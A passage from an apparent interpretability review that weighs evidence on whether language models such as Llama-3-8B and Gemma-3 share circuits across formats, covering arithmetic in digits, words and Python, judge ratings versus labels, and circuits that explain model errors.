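| Problems used | Answered rightly or wrongly | Answered rightly only |

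The two studies may have found similar amounts of sharing. The shared circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B has 784 neurons. If these come from lists of the length the paper gives, 200 neurons for each of 16 layers, then each format's list has 3,200 neurons, and about a quarter of them are on all three lists. Any two formats would then overlap by at least 784 / 5,616, or 0.14, which is almost exactly the figure for digits and English words. If so, the studies describe about the same evidence differently, one as a shared circuit and the other as only partial overlap.

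The choice of problems probably matters too. De Varda and colleagues found that models tend to succeed on number words when they use the digit neurons, so a study that keeps only the problems models solve would make the formats look more alike than they usually are.

The formats also pose different difficulties. The researchers chose Llama-3 models because they store every whole number up to 999 as one token, which suggests that all three formats write numbers in digits. A model could use the same circuit for "44" in an equation and in a line of Python, but need other components to read "forty-four". The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible, and would conflict only if someone extended the claim about shared circuits to number words.

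### Moving an answer or moving a calculation

The claim about failures depends mainly on a repair experiment. The researchers took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures on addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% on multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

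Copying activations between formats is a good test, but how to interpret the result depends on what the copied activations contain. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, traced the contents layer by layer in Llama-3-8B. In their word problems, the operation (such as "add") reaches the last position at around layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrive at layers 15 and 16, and the model does the calculation at around layer 18.

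They then copied activations at the last position from a problem that amounts to 5 + 3 into one that amounts to 11 − 7. At layer 14, this made the model more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7, so the copy had carried over the operation but not the numbers. From layer 15 on, it carried over the numbers as well. By layer 18, it carried over the whole answer, and the model answered 8.

The repair experiment used neurons from layer 16 onward, so it probably transferred many answers too. In the same study, a simple classifier could read the right answer from the last position more than half the time by layer 19, and up to 92% of the time in later layers for symbolic expressions. The researchers also labelled the shared neurons by what they respond to. For symbolic addition, about 79% of the labels concern the result, such as its range or digit pattern, and the rest concern the numbers being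 added.

Copying the activations of such neurons from a successful run on 44 + 22 may just insert the answer, 66, into the failed run. The repair would then have the same weakness as the repair of the Colored Objects circuit, where the experimenter supplied the answer. It would work even if the model had two separate adding mechanisms, as long as both sent their results to the same neurons near the output.

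A control that used different numbers in the donor run could help distinguish the possibilities. If the donor run had worked on 20 + 30, a patched model that answered 50 would indicate that the neurons carried an answer, while one that answered 66 would indicate that they carried something more general that helped the model do its own sum. The researchers describe a control with mismatched numbers but don't report figures for it in the text, and the share of corrected predictions alone wouldn't show which wrong answers the model gave.

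The main results are for copying from Python or word problems into symbolic expressions, so the failures it repaired were on the plain expressions. This is little evidence about why a model that can add digits fails on number words. Rewording a problem doesn't always make it harder for these models. On multiplication, Llama-3-8B was right 75.4% of the time with symbols, 65.3% with word problems and 96.9% with Python.

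Cheng and colleagues took activations from a problem with letters in place of numbers, where the right expression is *x* − *y*, and copied them into a problem that amounts to 5 + 3. Copied in the middle layers, these activations made the model favour 2. The first problem contained no numbers, so the activations could not have supplied the answer. The model must have taken the 5 and the 3 from the second problem and done the subtraction while processing it. This is good evidence that the two kinds of problem share a representation of the operation and a later stage that uses it. The result also held for multiplication and division, and when the two problems had unrelated wording.

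The neurons' labels are also evidence about whether the formats share an algorithm. A neuron's labels in the three formats had an average three-way overlap of 0.64, but they were identical for only about 31% of the labelled neurons. Both figures are well above chance. So the neurons often have related functions in different formats, though many also respond to different things.

### How the numbers reach the last position

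A third study of Llama-3-8B suggests the opposite. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the least communication between token positions that still lets the model do arithmetic. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the activation at each position with its average over prompts that have the same token there and the same operation, but different numbers elsewhere. The last position could then read from the others for two layers, and the rest of the calculation had to happen at that position.

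The table shows how often this stripped-down model was right on problems that the full model solves.

| Prompt | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols, as in "A + B =" | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| "The sum of A and B is", or "difference" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Word problem about cookies | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.001 | 0.020 |

If a circuit counts as shared only when it transfers between formats, then symbols and short verbal questions share a circuit that is not sufficient for word problems or Python. The study of shared neurons concluded that word problems and Python use the same circuit as symbols. But it did not intervene on the early layers or attention, which Mamidanna and colleagues restricted, so both results can be right about different stages of the computation.

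The model may still use its route for plain sums on word problems but need extra components as well, so its failure on them doesn't show that it abandons that route. Cheng and colleagues found that numbers in word problems also reach the last position at layers 15 and 16, the two layers that Mamidanna and colleagues left open. Perhaps word problems need positions to exchange information earlier, for instance to link each number to what it counts. Researchers could check by restoring early communication until the model solves word problems again, then blocking communication at layers 15 and 16. If performance collapsed, the two formats would share a route, with an additional first stage for word problems.

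### One judge with two ways to answer

The evidence for a division into stages is more direct, at least in one model, when only the form of the answer changes. People often use language models to grade text, and the grade can depend on the form of answer requested. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) compared the circuits for ratings with those for labels such as "Yes" and "No" in five models and on five kinds of judgement.

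They define the parts that both circuits contain as a shared evaluator, and the remaining parts as formatters that turn the judgement into a number or a label. For judging grammar in Gemma-3-12B, three heads belong to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit. The overlap is 3 of 17 heads, or 0.18. If the three shared heads do the judging and the other 14 only prepare the answer, this low overlap doesn't show that the model has two ways of judging grammar.

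Any two circuits that partly overlap have a shared part and two separate parts, so dividing them this way doesn't show what the parts do. Feldhus and colleagues tested the division in three ways.

Ablating the shared part destroyed the models' ratings. To check that this hadn't just broken the models, the researchers also ablated equally many random components and compared the effects on factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48% with the shared part ablated and to about 20% with random components ablated. In four models, ablating the shared part did less damage than ablating random components on nearly every test. In Gemma-3-12B it did more damage, lowering the clinical score from 79% to 18%, compared with about 56% for random components, so the shared part of that model is evidently used for more than judging.

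This control is fairly lenient. The random components could come from any layer, and removing early MLP blocks may damage everything the model does. In three of the five models, the shared part contains only MLP blocks. Since different tasks tend to share MLP blocks, such a shared part is weak evidence of a dedicated judge.

The researchers also steered the models by adding a direction to the shared part's activations. A direction found on grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating on a logic task from 2.75 to 4.94. But a direction found on similar-or-not questions lowered its similarity ratings from 2.86 to 2.08 instead of raising them. If the shared part sent the same signal in both formats, we would expect a direction from one format to work in the other. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failure to the formatter. Someone who identifies circuits by their signals could reasonably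 say instead that the same components send different signals for ratings and labels.

The last test measured transfer between formats. The researchers took the shared part's activations from a prompt that earned a rating of 5 and inserted them into a prompt that would otherwise have received a negative label. The table shows the percentage of labels that became positive.

| Model | Grammar | Logic | Similarity | Reviews | Helpfulness |
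|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 4 | – | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5 |

Several of the figures for grammar and helpfulness come from 26 prompts or fewer, but the contrast between models is clear. In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer almost always worked. This result supports a stronger conclusion than the arithmetic repair does, because a sum has the same answer in every format, so moving the answer looks the same as moving a calculation. Here the donor run would have produced "5", but the receiving run produced "Yes" or "Entailment", so the later layers must have translated the judgement into the form the prompt asked for. The question "One circuit or two?" therefore has a good answer in this model, which is that it uses one circuit for judging and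 separate ones for stating the result.

In the other models, the transfer mostly failed. Feldhus and colleagues think these models' formatters don't respond to the inserted pattern, especially when there are several labels to choose from. They acknowledge that the pattern could be specific to ratings, in which case the models would have no common judgement to transfer. In the reverse direction, inserting activations from a positive label into a rating prompt raised the average rating slightly in most cases but seldom brought it to 4 or 5. On grammar, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average rating from 2.29 to 1.65. So the evidence for a common judge is strong for one model in one direction and much weaker elsewhere.

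### Whether a circuit for right answers explains wrong ones

Calling a failure "the same circuit in a bad state" implies that the circuit can explain the failure. This needs checking because researchers usually find circuits on problems that the model solves, or test them by how well they produce the right answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked this by testing whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the full model.

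GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, four circuits for the task, including the original one with 26 heads, matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. There are only two names to choose from, so whenever a circuit didn't repeat the model's mistake, it gave the right answer. The circuits were therefore missing something that causes the model to make mistakes.

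This could happen partly because the model is nearly undecided when it makes a mistake, so a small disturbance changes its choice. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers on which the model was equally undecided, the gap shrank in several multiple-choice tests but remained in every IOI test. On a task of completing Python documentation, though, one circuit matched the model more often on its errors (69.4%) than on its right answers (65.6%).

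The researchers then added heads at particular positions to the original IOI circuit until it reproduced more of the model's errors. On new prompts, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on right answers fell by less than half a point. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

The expanded circuit made 137 errors that the original had missed, and these show in what sense the original was in a bad state. The inhibition heads normally steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues fed the inhibition heads' changed signals into the original circuit, it chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The influence came partly from the object in the sentence. When the added heads read information from the word "snack" instead of the real object, such as "bone", the right name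 returned on 107 prompts.

So the original heads can produce the model's mistakes when they are in the wrong state. But components outside the circuit put them in that state, so the circuit alone can't explain the failures. The same may be true of the arithmetic neurons that symbols, word problems and code share. Even if these neurons are in the wrong state whenever the model fails, the cause could be in the early layers and attention heads that the study left intact, and those components could differ between formats.

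Errors also complicate the comparison of digits with number words. The digit circuit comes mostly from right answers and the English circuit mostly from wrong ones, so some of the difference between them may be due to the errors rather than to English. One reason to suspect this is that De Varda and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a digit circuit found only on wrong answers didn't predict which English problems the model would solve (the correlation was −0.05), while one found on right answers did (0.38). There were fewer wrong answers, which may explain part of this gap.

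They also took samples in which the model was right 80% of the time in every format. The circuit from each format then predicted success in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. We would expect this if the model uses a common circuit to different degrees in different formats. An overlap calculated on these balanced samples would be a fairer measure of sharing than the overlap of 0.145.

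### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about which units to compare, even among units of the same size. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares two sets of attention heads, one chosen for the heads' causal effect on the model's answers and the other for how consistently the heads represent a concept, such as "antonym", across formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, the combined outputs of the causal heads grouped by format, while those of the consistent heads grouped by concept. Whether someone finds format-specific or shared processing in the same model can therefore depend on which heads they choose. If a circuit has to account for behaviour, the causal heads are the better candidates for inclusion, even though the other heads make the model look more systematic.

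The views also require a baseline for overlap, and problems written only in digits may not provide a stable one. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each addend, from one to eight. For each type, Sun ranked all the connections in Gemma-2-2B by importance, then treated two types as having equivalent circuits if the correlation between their rankings passed a threshold. All 64 types formed one family at a threshold of 0.4, about five families at 0.6, and 64 separate families near 1.

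The families at the middle threshold make some sense, because sums with the longer number first fell into a different family from sums with the longer number last, and accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points when only the order of the lengths changed. But if adding in digits already involves five circuits, it is unclear what it would mean for number words to use "the" digit circuit. A fair comparison would match the lengths of the numbers and count a change of format as a change of circuit only if it made more difference than a change of length. It would also use the same method for both formats, since two methods can disagree about a single task.

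The most promising disputed point is whether restoring a state restores the answer, because researchers can test it with a donor activation that doesn't contain the answer. For "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", they could take the activation for "44" from the digit version and copy it into an early layer at the end of "forty-four". The digit run hasn't processed the 22 at that position, so the activation can't supply 66. If the model then answered correctly, it would have done the addition in the word version, and its trouble with number words would lie in how it encodes them. If it still failed, it might have a separate mechanism for adding number words, the second number's activation might also need replacing, or the researchers might have chosen the wrong layer.

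Even if the repair succeeded, the views could still differ. Those who identify circuits with components in the weights would say that the model has one adding circuit, which number words put into a bad state. Those who identify circuits by their signals could say that the unrepaired model uses a different mechanism for words, since different signals reach the same components. But both would predict that improving how the model reads number words would improve its sums.
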